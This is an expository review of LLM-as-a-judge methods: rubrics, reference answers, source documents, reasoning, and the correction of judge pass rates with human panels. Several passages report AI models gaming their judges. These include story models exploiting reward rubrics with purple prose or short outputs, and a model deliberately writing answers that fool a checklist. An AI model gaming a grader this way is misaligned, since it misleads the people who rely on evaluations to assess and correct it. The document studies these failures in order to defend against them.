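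The evidence from fiction is stronger because people read the results. In *POLARIS*, Rajendhran, Russell and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, to write long stories. They used 1,388 published stories, each paired with a prompt that a model had inferred from the text. For each prompt, Qwen wrote five stories, and the researchers added the published one as a sixth. Gemini 3 Flash scored all six with a rubric that gave up to 100 points for strengths such as character and voice, and deducted up to 151 for faults such as incoherence, clichés and overwrought language. A program separately penalised repetition and stories of the wrong length.

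Two annotators then rated 60 pieces of writing without knowing which model wrote each one. Counting ties as half a win, the trained model beat the original in 67.5% of comparisons, with a margin of error from 55% to 80%. It roughly tied with a model three times its size, at 51.2%. The improvement over the original is probably real, since the whole range is above 50%, but the test was small and the annotators agreed only moderately about overall quality (a weighted kappa of 0.364).

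The training judge seems to have overestimated the gain. Gemini also compared the models' stories on a different set of prompts, and its Elo ratings imply that the trained model would beat the original 87% of the time and the larger model 68% of the time. The different prompts may explain some of the gap between these figures and the annotators', and inconsistent human ratings would pull the annotators' figures toward 50%. But the annotators complained of heavy, jargon-filled prose and contradictory details, so the model may have learned some habits that the judge rated more highly than readers did.

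### What differed

Most of the method's success does not depend on the human stories, though they are its most distinctive part. GPT-5.4, which took no part in the training, scored the original model at 18.5 on the same rubric and the trained one at 52.1. A version trained without the human stories reached 49.7. The stories helped more when the prompt asked for 8,000 to 12,000 words, raising the score from 37.7 to 44.1. Training the model to imitate the human stories, without a judge, lowered its score to −60.6.

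The rubric is a more plausible explanation. It could deduct more points for faults than it awarded for strengths, whereas the rubrics that Mahmoud and colleagues studied mostly rewarded added content. Rajendhran and colleagues also corrected the reward when they saw models exploit it. They added the penalty for overwrought language because rewarding strengths had produced purple prose. They scaled down the reward for shorter stories, which had scored too well because they had fewer sentences for the judge to fault.

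The amount of training may matter just as much. The story model trained for 160 steps on about 6,400 of its own stories, and its scores were still rising when training ended. The models in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* produced more than a million answers over 1,200 steps, and their scores began to rise rapidly only after at least 700 steps. Training may have ended too early for the story model to find a comparable trick.

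The experiments can't separate these explanations, because the studies also differed in their tasks, models and judges. A direct test would be to train the story model for ten times as long, with and without the penalties for faults, and have people rate its stories at regular intervals. If readers' ratings fell in both versions while Gemini's scores kept rising, the short training run would be the better explanation of the original success. If readers' ratings fell only in the version without penalties, the rubric would explain more of that success.

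## Rubrics, reference answers and what the judge is shown

The rubric may explain why the story model in the previous section improved. Rewriting the rubric is also the easiest fix to try when a judge reacts to surface features or misses real differences.

### A rubric that requires evidence

The paragraph about text-message reminders in the first section shows how a rubric's wording can affect a judge's assessment. The original version wrongly concluded that patients had become more likely to turn up, and the repaired version corrected this. The table compares three criteria for judging whether the argument is sound.

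| Kind of criterion | Wording | Original | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | The argument is clear, convincing and well supported. Score it from 0 to 4. | Depends on the judge's impression | Depends on the judge's impression |
| Visible features | Give one point each for a conclusion, figures, a named place and a comparison between months. | 4 | 4 |
| Evidence of soundness | Quote the conclusion and the figures behind it. Calculate whether the figures support it. Give 4 if they do, 2 if they leave it open and 0 if they contradict it. Give no credit for the mere presence of figures. | 0 | 4 |

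The third criterion makes the judge do the calculation that exposes the error. It also lets a person check the verdict quickly, because the judge has to write out the quotations and the calculation.

The judge may still get the arithmetic wrong, as GPT-4 did with the bill for the books. A criterion about calculations won't catch a missing "may", so the rubric needs another criterion, such as "For each claim, quote the words that show how certain or general it is, then quote the evidence that justifies them." These criteria are illustrations, and nobody has measured how well they work.

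The third criterion ends with a do-not-reward clause, one of seven standard rubric repairs in *PReMISE* (Roy, Pujari and colleagues, 2026). Another repair caps the score of an answer with a fatal flaw, so that good style can't make up for a false claim. A third repair replaces abstract wording such as "shows good reasoning" with things a judge can look for, like stated assumptions and conclusions that follow from them.

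### How much rubrics have helped

In a 2024 study by Murugadoss and colleagues, detailed rubrics added almost nothing to the performance of the best judge, GPT-4 Turbo. They compared a prompt that asked only for a score from 1 to 5, a prompt that also named the criterion, and a prompt that defined the criterion and described every score. GPT-4 Turbo's average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.414 with the first prompt to 0.468 with the second, and was 0.469 with the third.

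The full rubric had mixed effects on weaker models, raising the correlation from 0.294 to 0.352 for Llama 3 8B but lowering it from 0.367 to 0.334 for Phi-3. Averaged over the models, it raised the correlations by 0.056 and 0.067 on two collections of stories, but by only 0.007 on news summaries. The models' criteria for a fluent summary may have been close to people's already.

In April 2026, Lail and Markham found a clearer benefit from adding one sentence to a generic prompt. They used 1,753 questions from the RewardBench 2 benchmark and wrote a sentence for each of its five categories before collecting any data. For mathematics, they told the judge to focus on valid reasoning, correct steps and an accurate final answer. With the added sentences, GPT-5.4 picked the right answer out of four for 74.7% of the questions, up from 71.7%.

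Most of the gain came from mathematics, where accuracy rose by 12 points, and safety, where it rose by 3.3. The other three categories showed no clear change. Under the generic prompt, the judge had to consider creativity and depth, which matter little when only one answer to a mathematics problem is correct.

The sentence seems to have helped mainly by breaking ties, which this test counts as errors. Ties fell from 20.4% of the questions to 17.4%, and accuracy rose by the same amount. The judge therefore chose a wrong answer outright on 7.9% of the questions with or without the sentence.

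Lail and Markham also tried showing the judge another question with an answer and its score. This raised accuracy by one or two points. An example from a different category worked as well as one from the same category, so seeing one probably helped the judge use the scale consistently rather than understand the task. The example made almost no difference when the researchers averaged eight scores for each answer. Accuracy was then 81.5% without an example and 81.7% with a bad answer, the most useful kind of example. The one-sentence criterion still added 2.1 points.

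Averaging cut ties to 4.5%, but it also raised outright wrong choices from 7.9% to 14.0%, because it broke some ties in favor of the wrong answer. The accuracy figure doesn't show this increase. If a person would have reviewed the ties, averaging could let more errors through.

Rubrics hardly help when the standard is human preference. Roy and colleagues compared their best set of 20 criteria with no rubric on four human preference datasets. DeepSeek-V3 agreed with people on 68.6% of pairs with the rubric and 67.8% without it, and Kimi K2.5 on 70.5% and 70.3%. The smaller Qwen3-32B did slightly worse with the rubric. Soumik's rubric also changed agreement on MT-Bench by at most about two points. A rubric is more likely to help when the judge's default standard of quality differs from the quality being measured, as it did in mathematics.

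### Judges that do not follow their rubric

A rubric can't help much if the judge reaches its overall verdict in some other way. Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, tested this on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult requests. Four judges compared pairs of answers on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers predicted the overall verdict from the five ratings and calculated how much of its variation the ratings could not explain:

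unexplained share = Σ(actual verdict − predicted verdict)² / Σ(actual verdict − average verdict)²

The share is 0% if the five ratings always determine the verdict and 100% if they don't help predict it. It was 26% for GPT-4o-mini, 45% for GPT-3.5 Turbo, 52% for QwQ-32B and 71% for DeepSeek-R1-32B. Turning off reasoning raised the last two figures to about 60% and 90%.

Some of this variation may be legitimate. The prompt told the judges to decide how much each criterion mattered for each request, so a judge could reasonably give correctness more weight in a coding question than in a poem. The researchers' model used the same weights for every request, so such a change would appear as unexplained variation. Their program also recorded "no preference" when it could not find a verdict in a judge's reply.

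The five ratings were also nearly interchangeable, with correlations above 0.93 for most pairs of criteria. Good answers tend to be good in several ways, but greater completeness should often make an answer less concise. The five ratings may all reflect one general impression of each answer.

A program can guarantee that the total score follows the rubric by asking the judge about each criterion separately and adding up the points, as HealthBench does. But the judge's separate answers may still reflect the same general impression. When Feuer and colleagues tried separate questions, the scores changed a good deal but the ranking of the models stayed the same.

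### Checklists that reward visible features

A judge can also follow its rubric faithfully and still reward formatting, because a rubric that looks objective can include people's taste for it. Roy and colleagues used a program to derive criteria from 1,000 pairs of answers, where people had preferred one answer in each pair. From a collection of expert conversations, the program produced criteria that rewarded comparisons in tables, labelled section headers, consistent indentation and exact numbers. A judge using them would score a comparison written as a paragraph lower than the same comparison in a table.

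An answer can also appear to meet a criterion about substance without meeting it. For example, one of the derived criteria requires an answer to base its claims on evidence, but a writer can satisfy a careless judge by adding citations and technical terms without supporting the claims.

Roy and colleagues measured this weakness with what they call the verified fool rate. For each criterion, Kimi K2 Thinking wrote 500 answers designed to earn a high score while defeating the criterion's purpose. DeepSeek-V3 scored them from 0 to 10, and Mistral Large 3 checked whether the answers that scored at least 7 were successful tricks. The rate is the share of all 500 answers that Mistral Large 3 confirmed, and it averaged 46.4% for the derived criteria.

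The researchers then applied their repairs, keeping only changes that did not reduce agreement between judges on a set of test cases. This lowered the fool rate to 36.0%. Agreement among three judges, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, fell only slightly, from 0.531 to 0.519. Without the requirement to preserve agreement, the fool rate fell to 29.9% and alpha to 0.488.

A rubric with high agreement can still be easy to fool. Among earlier methods, criteria from Inverse CAI had an alpha of 0.558 and a fool rate of 51.7%, while those from Auto-Rubric had a lower alpha, 0.319, and a lower fool rate, 29.7%. But Auto-Rubric's criteria were so narrow that they applied to just 3% of the prompts in one collection, which left little for an attacker to exploit. A low fool rate is therefore not enough to show that a rubric is useful.

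The improvement from the repairs is also less certain than it looks. When three people checked 42 high-scoring answers, they confirmed only 16 of the 22 that the verifier had called tricks. A rubric that made the judge stricter about everything would also lower the fool rate, since fewer answers of any kind would reach 7. The judges' accuracy on human preferences barely changed after the repairs, from 65.0% to 64.9%, but this doesn't rule out general strictness, because a stricter judge could still score the same answer higher in each pair. A better test would also count how many honest answers still reach 7.

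### The choice of scale

*Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the range of the scoring scale affects how closely models agree with people. Twelve graduate students and six models scored the same 150 items on scales of 0 to 5, 0 to 10 and 0 to 100. The researchers compared the two groups' average scores using the intraclass correlation, which is lower when one group consistently scores higher than the other.

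Agreement was highest on the 0 to 5 scale, at 0.853, followed by 0.840 for 0 to 100 and 0.805 for 0 to 10. But the best scale varied by task, with 0 to 10 doing best on MT-Bench and 0 to 100 on a test of sentence similarity. Each of these results covers only 25 items, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

Both groups could give fractions such as 3.5, so the result doesn't show that judges do better with fewer possible scores. The students were also slightly less consistent with one another on the 0 to 10 scale, which may partly explain its lower agreement.

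Agreement depended much more on the task than on the scale. On the 0 to 5 scale, agreement was 0.905 for sentence similarity, 0.582 for news summaries and 0.517 for MT-Bench. Changing the scale is easy but won't make a judge good at assessing open-ended work.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Small judges benefit much more from reasoning. *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) compared several remedies using small Qwen 3 models on RewardBench, the predecessor of the benchmark that Lail and Markham used. The table shows the 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy, averaged over four categories, and the compute each remedy used relative to the plain prompt.

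| Judge | Accuracy | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 79.1% | 1.0 |
| Three verdicts combined | 80.0% | 3.0 |
| Seven worked examples | 83.6% | 8.2 |
| Rubric | 84.0% | 1.3 |
| Reference answer by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 85.3% | 1.4 |
| Reasoning | 89.7% | 1.8 |

Reasoning helped most with the difficult conversations, raising accuracy from 60.1% to 78.8%, and with mathematics and code, raising it from 77.1% to 96.1%. Combining three verdicts given without reasoning hardly helped, probably because the judge kept making the same mistakes.

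Safety was the exception, where the rubric reached 95.3% compared with 87.7% for reasoning. The rubric explained what a correct refusal should contain and when refusing would be wrong. A judge can't work out a particular safety policy through more reasoning, so it needs to be given the policy.

Reasoning also requires some basic ability. The smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, scored below chance (50%) on difficult conversations and safety even when it reasoned first. The study doesn't show how much reasoning would help a much stronger judge.

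### Reference answers

A reference answer can supply knowledge that a judge lacks and can't get by reasoning. For *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025), financial professionals wrote 160 questions with full answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 corrected mathematics and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people marked each of the 1,200 answers as correct or incorrect. The researchers dropped the 14% of cases without a clear majority.

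Five of the models then judged the answers. The table shows their agreement with the experts, measured by kappa, on questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly. The last column covers the questions that the judge itself had answered wrongly.

| Reference answer in the prompt | All these questions | Questions the judge got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Written by an expert | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| Written by GPT-4o and confirmed as correct | 0.61 | 0.52 |
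| None | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| Deliberately wrong | 0.21 | 0.24 |

Without a reference answer, the judges were poor at marking questions they could not answer themselves. Giving them an expert's answer helped a lot, since comparing an answer with a correct solution is easier than finding the solution. With expert answers, even the small Qwen 2.5 7B judged better than GPT-4o did without references.

A judge's own answer makes a poor reference. When GPT-4o used its own answers as references for pairwise judging, its kappa was 0.16 on the questions it couldn't answer. Published references can be wrong too. Krumdick and colleagues found a wrong answer or faulty reasoning in 15 of the 40 original MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 wrote. Judges did worse with the deliberately wrong references in the table than with no reference, so someone who knows the subject needs to check each reference before a judge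 uses it.

These questions all had clear right answers, but a story, summary or research plan can be good in many ways, and a reference shows only one. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that this can make a reference harmful. In its test, Gemini 2.5 Flash looked for factual errors in 632 sentences from news summaries. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of faulty sentences flagged and the share of correct sentences left unflagged. Guessing would score 0.5.

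| Judge sees the summary and | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 0.565 | 80% |
| A human-written reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| The article | 0.769 | 31% |
| The article and the reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The judge did much worse when it was shown a good reference summary along with the article. It probably treated facts missing from the reference as unsupported, even when they were in the article. For example, if an article reports a fire's cause and cost but the reference mentions only the cause, a summary that correctly gives the cost would look wrong to the judge.

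On questions with a single correct answer, the same judge scored 0.919 with a reference and 0.852 with the source material. Part of this advantage is automatic, because a correct answer repeats the reference. For open-ended work, several references would cover more of the acceptable answers, but a good new draft could still differ from them all.

### Showing the judge the source

Kumar and colleagues asked more broadly how much a judge's performance depends on the material it sees. In one example, someone asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house. An AI assistant retrieved three passages and replied that they did not contain enough information to say, although one of them gave a price range per square foot. The reply looked cautious and sensible, and a judge that saw only the reply found no error in three attempts. The judge caught the mistake once it could read the passages.

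The researchers then asked three judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, whether each of 1,100 claims was supported. The judges' balanced accuracy ranged from 0.565 to 0.587 without the source documents and from 0.775 to 0.795 with them. Paying for a stronger judge made up for almost none of the missing information, even though the most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest.

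Showing the judge more source text does not always improve its judgments. On 166 answers based on retrieved passages, it found 90.8% of the marked errors when it saw only the three source sentences closest to each claim (11% of the text), and 92.7% when it saw the whole source. Numbering the source sentences and requiring a citation for every complaint cut false complaints from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer. In a related test, showing the judge a source from an unrelated question raised false complaints from 12.4 to 20.9.

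Source material appears to help a judge find errors, while instructions appear to reduce false complaints. Kumar and colleagues tested every combination of showing the question, showing the source and listing the requirements explicitly, then averaged the effect of each addition over every possible order. Showing the source raised the share of errors found by 32 percentage points, and listing the requirements removed 3.59 false complaints per error-free answer. A rubric can therefore help a judge decide what to report, but the judge still needs to see the source to find contradictions with it.

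This breakdown is less reliable than the test with 1,100 claims, because the researchers calculated it after their planned prediction about all the factors had failed, and because it relies on a small model to decide whether a complaint matched a marked error. On a larger sample of similar answers, a stricter method based on quoted text showed no gain in detection from showing the judge the source. The source also added only about a point of balanced accuracy on summaries of long documents, and it reduced the share of errors found in translations from English.

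### Revising work on a judge's advice

Missing information does more damage when a system acts on the judge's complaints. Kumar and colleagues had models answer prompts from three benchmarks and then revise their answers once using feedback from Gemini 2.5 Flash. IFEval tests whether an answer follows instructions such as a word limit, HaluEval contains factual questions, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. They measured the results with automatic checks rather than a judge.

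| Feedback | IFEval: instructions met | HaluEval: correct answers | GSM8K: correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before revision | 84% | 77% | 88% |
| From a judge without the material | 70% | 73% | 85% |
| From a judge with the material | 88% | 78% | 86% |
| Only an instruction to revise | 87% | 74% | 69% |
| From the automatic check | 90% | 81% | 91% |

On IFEval, models revising with feedback from the judge without the material fixed 90 failures but broke 331 instructions that their answers had already met. The judge had wrongly complained about 185 of these, and the models broke the other 146 while changing something else. When told only to revise, they fixed 98 failures and broke 56 instructions. On a sample of 300 answers, the share of instructions met fell from 85.1% to 73.1% after one round of feedback and to 68.3% after three.

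The IFEval comparison is an extreme case, because the judge saw neither the user's request nor the instructions. In a milder version, the judge saw everything in the request except the requirements on things like length and format, and the share of instructions met still fell by 8 points. On HaluEval, the judge saw the question and lacked only the background facts. The answers got slightly worse, but the decline was no clearer than when the model was only told to revise. On GSM8K, the drop could be due to chance.

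A system needs the right material and a judge that can use it. The choice of judge mattered more here than in the test with 1,100 claims. When Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced Gemini and could see the material, its feedback raised accuracy on HaluEval by 15.7 points, compared with 1.3 for Gemini's. On GSM8K, Haiku's feedback raised accuracy by 5.7 points, while Gemini's lowered it by 2.

### Which remedies address which fault

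A remedy can make a judge less reactive to surface features, more sensitive to real differences, or both. The table shows the evidence for each effect separately, and each cell gives the figures before and after the remedy.

| Remedy | Reactions to surface features | Real differences |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, in a small Qwen 3 judge | Consistency when the wrong answer is padded: 73.9% to 83.5% | Accuracy: 79.1% to 89.7% |
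| Rubric, in Doddapaneni and colleagues' test | Score kept after harmless edits: 71% to 96% | Planted factual errors caught: 46% to 27% |
| Repairs to a rubric | Successful tricks: 46.4% to 36.0% | Agreement with human preferences: 65.0% to 64.9% |
| One-sentence criterion | Not measured | Right answer chosen: 71.7% to 74.7% |
| Expert's reference answer | Not measured | Kappa with experts: 0.46 to 0.69 |
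| Source document | Not measured | Balanced accuracy: about 0.58 to 0.78 |

Of these remedies, only reasoning has good evidence of improving both. With reasoning, Jayarao and colleagues' judge also kept its verdict more often when the answers swapped places (consistency rose from 83.4% to 91.3%) and when the prompt claimed that 90% of people preferred one of them (86.6% to 91.8%). Soumik found less benefit. Reasoning weakened two judges' preference for markdown but did not reliably reduce the preference for longer answers.

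The figures in the last column measure something different from Chen and colleagues' sensitivity score, R. Most come from ordinary right and wrong answers, which usually differ in many ways, so they don't show that a judge would notice one missing hedge. A researcher could test this by giving a judge Chen and colleagues' substantive and surface edits, with and without each remedy.

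## Checking and correcting a judge with a human panel

After improving a judge's rubric or giving it the source material, a team still needs to measure how often the verdicts are wrong and in which direction. The team can do this by comparing them with a human panel's grades, a process known as calibration, and can then correct the judge's overall results.

### Choosing the items and the graders

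Ordinary work contains many easy cases, so a panel should also grade some borderline work, such as essays that only just pass or fail. Netflix does this for a judge that checks AI-written explanations of why a film is recommended. According to FORSMILE's *NetflixのAI審査員（LLM-as-a-Judge）* (2026), Netflix's experts define a good explanation and write difficult examples by hand. Trained graders then pass or fail each explanation and give a reason. Another model compares the judge's reasons with the graders', because a judge can reject a bad explanation for a fault it doesn't have.

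The graders should not know who or what produced the work, since such labels influence people as well as models. Chen and colleagues have designed a stricter procedure for labelling scientific claims but have not yet carried it out. Each grader would see one sentence at a time with its evidence. Sentences from the better and worse versions of an answer would appear in random order, so graders couldn't tell which version a sentence came from or use the length of the whole answer as a clue.

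In the same design, three people grade every sentence without seeing one another's grades, and the majority grade is final. If graders discussed the items first, they would agree more often, but their agreement would no longer show how clear the standard was.

### The human ceiling

The human ceiling is a rough limit on how well a judge can agree with people, based on how well people agree with one another. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, published in July 2026, estimated it by leaving out one annotator at a time and comparing that person with the others. On PandaLM, a set of general requests, people reached a kappa of 0.920 and the best judge reached 0.753, so the judge had clear room to improve. The estimate excluded cases that most annotators called a tie, and including them might have lowered the ceiling.

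On 200 technical questions, people scored only 0.562 and the best judge scored 0.620. The judge may have been closer to the average view, because individuals have quirks that the rest of the panel doesn't share, so its higher score doesn't show that it knew better than the people. A low human score can also mean that the instructions were vague, in which case the team should rewrite them and have the panel grade again before blaming the judge.

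### Experts, lay readers and differences of taste

The right panel depends on the quality being judged. A legal opinion needs lawyers, because other readers can miss a made-up statute in fluent prose. A publisher of popular fiction may care more about ordinary readers. Lay readers and critics seem to value different features of a story, so averaging their votes can produce a standard that neither group holds. Suppose five critics all prefer story A and five lay readers all prefer story B. The panel is tied, and a judge that also called a tie would match the panel while disagreeing with all ten people. It is better to report the judge's agreement with each group separately.

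People in the same group can also have a real disagreement, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did over explanatory phrases. The annotator who thought these phrases changed a claim agreed with the others on 87.7% of the main set of pairs, so carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The instructions didn't cover the question, and a team could settle it by adding a rule. No rule can settle whether a sad ending is better than a happy one, so in cases like that the team should keep the split and report that, say, 60% of readers preferred one story.

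Having graders judge some items again a few weeks later helps separate differences in taste from uncertainty. A grader who reverses a verdict was probably unsure, while two graders who stick to opposite verdicts probably have different standards.

### Correcting a pass rate

Suppose a judge passes 70% of a large set of essays, and the school wants to know what share its panel would have passed. The answer depends on two error rates. Sensitivity here means the share of essays passed by the panel that the judge also passes. This is different from the sensitivity score R, which concerns edits. Specificity is the share of essays failed by the panel that the judge also fails. The correction is:

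true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If sensitivity is 0.90 and specificity is 0.60, the true rate is (0.70 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.30 / 0.50, or 60%. The table shows why, using 1,000 essays as an example.

| | Judge passes | Judge fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel would pass | 540 | 60 | 600 |
| Panel would fail | 160 | 240 | 400 |
| Total | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

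The judge wrongly passes 160 essays and wrongly fails 60, so its pass rate is 10 points too high. The correction fixes the pass rate but can't identify which 160 essays the judge wrongly passed.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applied it to judges and showed that whether a judge overstates or understates the pass rate depends on the true rate. The judge in this example overstates pass rates below 80% and understates those above it. It also halves the differences between systems. If another set of essays had a true pass rate of 70%, the judge would pass 75%, so a real gap of 10 points between the two sets would look like 5.

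*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) warns that a lenient judge can look accurate overall when most work deserves to pass, even if its specificity is very low. The same problem affects judges that monitor live systems for failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examined a judge that recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns in an AI system handling transactions. If a judge catches a fifth of all failures and raises no false alarms, a reported failure rate of 2% means a true rate of 10%. Unless people have also checked some of the work, a reported rate near zero is weak evidence that failures are rare.

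The two error rates must come from essays like those the judge is scoring, so the hard examples are useful for finding weaknesses but unsuitable for this correction. If the judge's specificity were only 0.40 on borderline essays, using that figure would correct the observed 70% to 33% instead of 60%. A team needs a separate random sample for the correction, or at least random samples of the essays that the panel passes and fails.

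### How many human labels are enough

The panel grades only a sample, so the sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues' method includes this uncertainty. Leaving out some small-sample adjustments, the 95% margin of error is about:

margin = 1.96 × √[o(1 − o)/n + t² × a(1 − a)/m₁ + (1 − t)² × b(1 − b)/m₀] / (a + b − 1)

Here o is the observed pass rate, t the corrected rate, a the sensitivity and b the specificity. The judge scores n essays, and the panel passes m₁ and fails m₀ of the essays it grades. Having the judge score more essays shrinks only the first term under the root, because the other two depend on the size of the panel's sample. A weak judge increases the uncertainty from all three terms, because the divisor, a + b − 1, is small.

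Suppose the panel grades 100 essays and passes 60 of them. Even with unlimited verdicts from the judge, the margin of error is about 15 points, so the true pass rate could be from 45% to 75%. Cutting the margin to 5 points would take about 920 human labels. Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 labels are enough for an interval less than 10 points wide, but the corrected pass rate in that example is zero, and cutting the interval off at zero makes it narrower.

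*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) shows how rough a correction from a small sample can be. An automatic scorer measured a difference of 11.3 percentage points between two experimental conditions. A correction based on 48 calibration examples per condition reduced this to 3.2 points, while the study's main rater, itself a language model, measured 7.0. The corrected figure was about as far from the rater's as the original was, and the paper says so few examples can't support a precise result.

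A school with 100 human labels could instead ignore the judge and report the panel's own pass rate. That would have a margin of error of about 10 points, compared with 15 for the corrected result from the judge in this example. According to Lee and colleagues' formula, the corrected result can be more accurate than the panel alone only if the judge is right at least 85% of the time, assuming it is equally accurate on work that should pass and work that should fail. Lee and colleagues tested seven judges on Chatbot Arena, and none was good enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even GPT-4.1-mini was good enough.

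### Combining the panel with the judge

A better method starts from the panel's result and uses the judge to adjust it. The version called PPI++, short for prediction-powered inference, calculates:

estimate = panel's pass rate + λ × (judge's pass rate on everything − judge's pass rate on the panel's sample)

Suppose the panel passes 57 of 100 randomly chosen essays. The judge passes 66 of the same 100, but 70% of all the essays, so the sample was probably slightly worse than average and the panel's figure should go up. The increase is the 4-point difference between the judge's two pass rates, multiplied by a weight λ that is larger when the judge's verdicts follow the panel's more closely. Here the best value of λ is about 0.57, so the estimate is 57 + 0.57 × 4, or about 59%.

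The table gives calculated margins of error, in percentage points, for the three methods when the true pass rate is 60% and the judge has scored a very large number of essays.

| Judge | Human labels | Panel alone | Correction formula | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.60 | 100 | 9.6 | 15.2 | 8.1 |
| Sensitivity 0.90, specificity 0.60 | 1,000 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Both 0.95 | 100 | 9.6 | 4.7 | 4.3 |

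PPI++ makes 100 human labels worth about 140 with the weaker judge and about 500 with the stronger one, so a judge can save a lot of human work only if it is already good.

Researchers have proposed several methods of this kind. One, described in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), estimates two rates: how often the panel passes essays that the judge passed, and how often it passes essays that the judge failed. In the table of 1,000 essays, those rates are 540 of 700 and 60 of 300. The method then applies them to the essays that only the judge has scored. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) found that this method and PPI++ both make better use of the labels than the correction formula.

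The correction formula still has one advantage over PPI++, which is that it can use older labels from a set with a different pass rate, as long as the judge's two error rates haven't changed. PPI++ needs a random sample of the work being measured.

### Reusing labels for a different model

That condition often fails, because a judge can miss one model's mistakes more often than another's. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) tested this by having Mistral Large judge two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on questions with known answers. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points.

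| Method | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +0.3 | +4.8 |
| Judge's raw verdicts | −4.6 | −12.7 |
| Correction formula, same labels for both models | −8.9 | −33.0 |
| Correction formula, separate labels for each | −3.7 | −0.2 |
| PPI++, separate labels for each | −0.9 | +14.9 |

In biology, Gemma was the better model, but the judge rated Qwen higher, and the correction with shared labels made the error much larger. The corrected estimate's margin of error excluded the true value, so a reader would have been confident in the wrong model. The judge could barely tell Gemma's right answers from its wrong ones. Its sensitivity and specificity summed to 1.09 for Gemma's answers and 1.38 for Qwen's, where guessing gives 1.00.

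Using separate labels for each model removed the false confidence, but the correction formula then gave a range from −64 to +53 points, too wide to be useful. PPI++ identified the right winner but overstated its lead. In mathematics, the judge's quality did not clearly differ between the two models, yet the shared correction still showed a clear winner when the models were nearly tied.

Fiedler recommends reporting the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with margins of error, and making a weaker claim when either rate is low or differs between models. Few teams can check every case. For example, *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a classifier to estimate how often different reviewers of a paper made similar points. In calibration, the classifier correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. The researchers then applied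 those error rates to 65,704 pairs, including pairs from two human reviewers, which the calibration set did not include. They acknowledge that their assumption that the error rates also hold for these pairs is plausible but untested.

### Labels that surface features can predict

All these methods treat the human labels as correct, but a judge can agree with the labels without assessing quality. Chen and colleagues measured how well surface features alone, such as length, punctuation, formatting and short sequences of characters, could predict the labels in public datasets. They trained predictors on part of each dataset and tested them on the rest. The table shows how often the predictors picked the preferred answer in a pair, where guessing would score 50%.

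| Dataset | Source of the labels | Pairs | Labels predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 2,575 | 67.4% |
| RewardBench | How each pair was built | 2,985 | 62.4% |
| RewardBench 2 | How each pair was built | 5,926 | 62.4% |
| RM-Bench | How each pair was built | 3,981 | 54.7% |
| Chen and colleagues' earlier dataset | How each pair was built | 5,078 | 99.6% |

The last row is an extreme case. The preferred answers in that dataset all had similar lengths, so a judge could agree with nearly every label just by counting words.

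The audit doesn't show that judges use these shortcuts. The predictors had learned from each dataset's own labels, which a judge normally hasn't seen. The patterns also seem mostly specific to each dataset. Chen and colleagues could train on one dataset and test on another for only two of the 20 possible combinations, and the kappas were just 0.157 and 0.109.

The audit shows that some agreement figures mean little. On MT-Bench, human experts agreed with one another on 81% of votes when ties were excluded, only about 14 points above what surface features could predict. This gap is approximate because the two figures come from different sets of pairs. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting the judge's agreement alongside the surface predictor's score and the human ceiling.

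### RM-Bench's crossed styles

RM-Bench did best in the audit because its designers varied style on purpose. Each question has a right answer and a wrong one, each written in three styles: concise, detailed, and detailed with markdown. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons.

| Right answer's style | Against concise wrong answer | Against detailed wrong answer | Against markdown wrong answer |
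|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Same style | Wrong answer is more elaborate | Wrong answer is more elaborate |
| Detailed | Right answer is more elaborate | Same style | Wrong answer is more elaborate |
| Markdown | Right answer is more elaborate | Right answer is more elaborate | Same style |

A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would average 50%, because it would be right in three comparisons, wrong in three, and have to guess in the other three. If a judge does well when the styles match but badly when the wrong answer is more elaborate, it can recognise the right answer, but style sways it. If it does badly even when the styles match, it is probably missing the error.

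### Two explanations of the MT-Bench result

MT-Bench's score surprised Chen and colleagues, who had expected human votes to be harder to predict from surface features than labels that follow from how a pair was built. They suggest that either their theory of why labels become predictable is incomplete or the people who voted were themselves largely choosing longer answers, but they can't tell which explanation is right.

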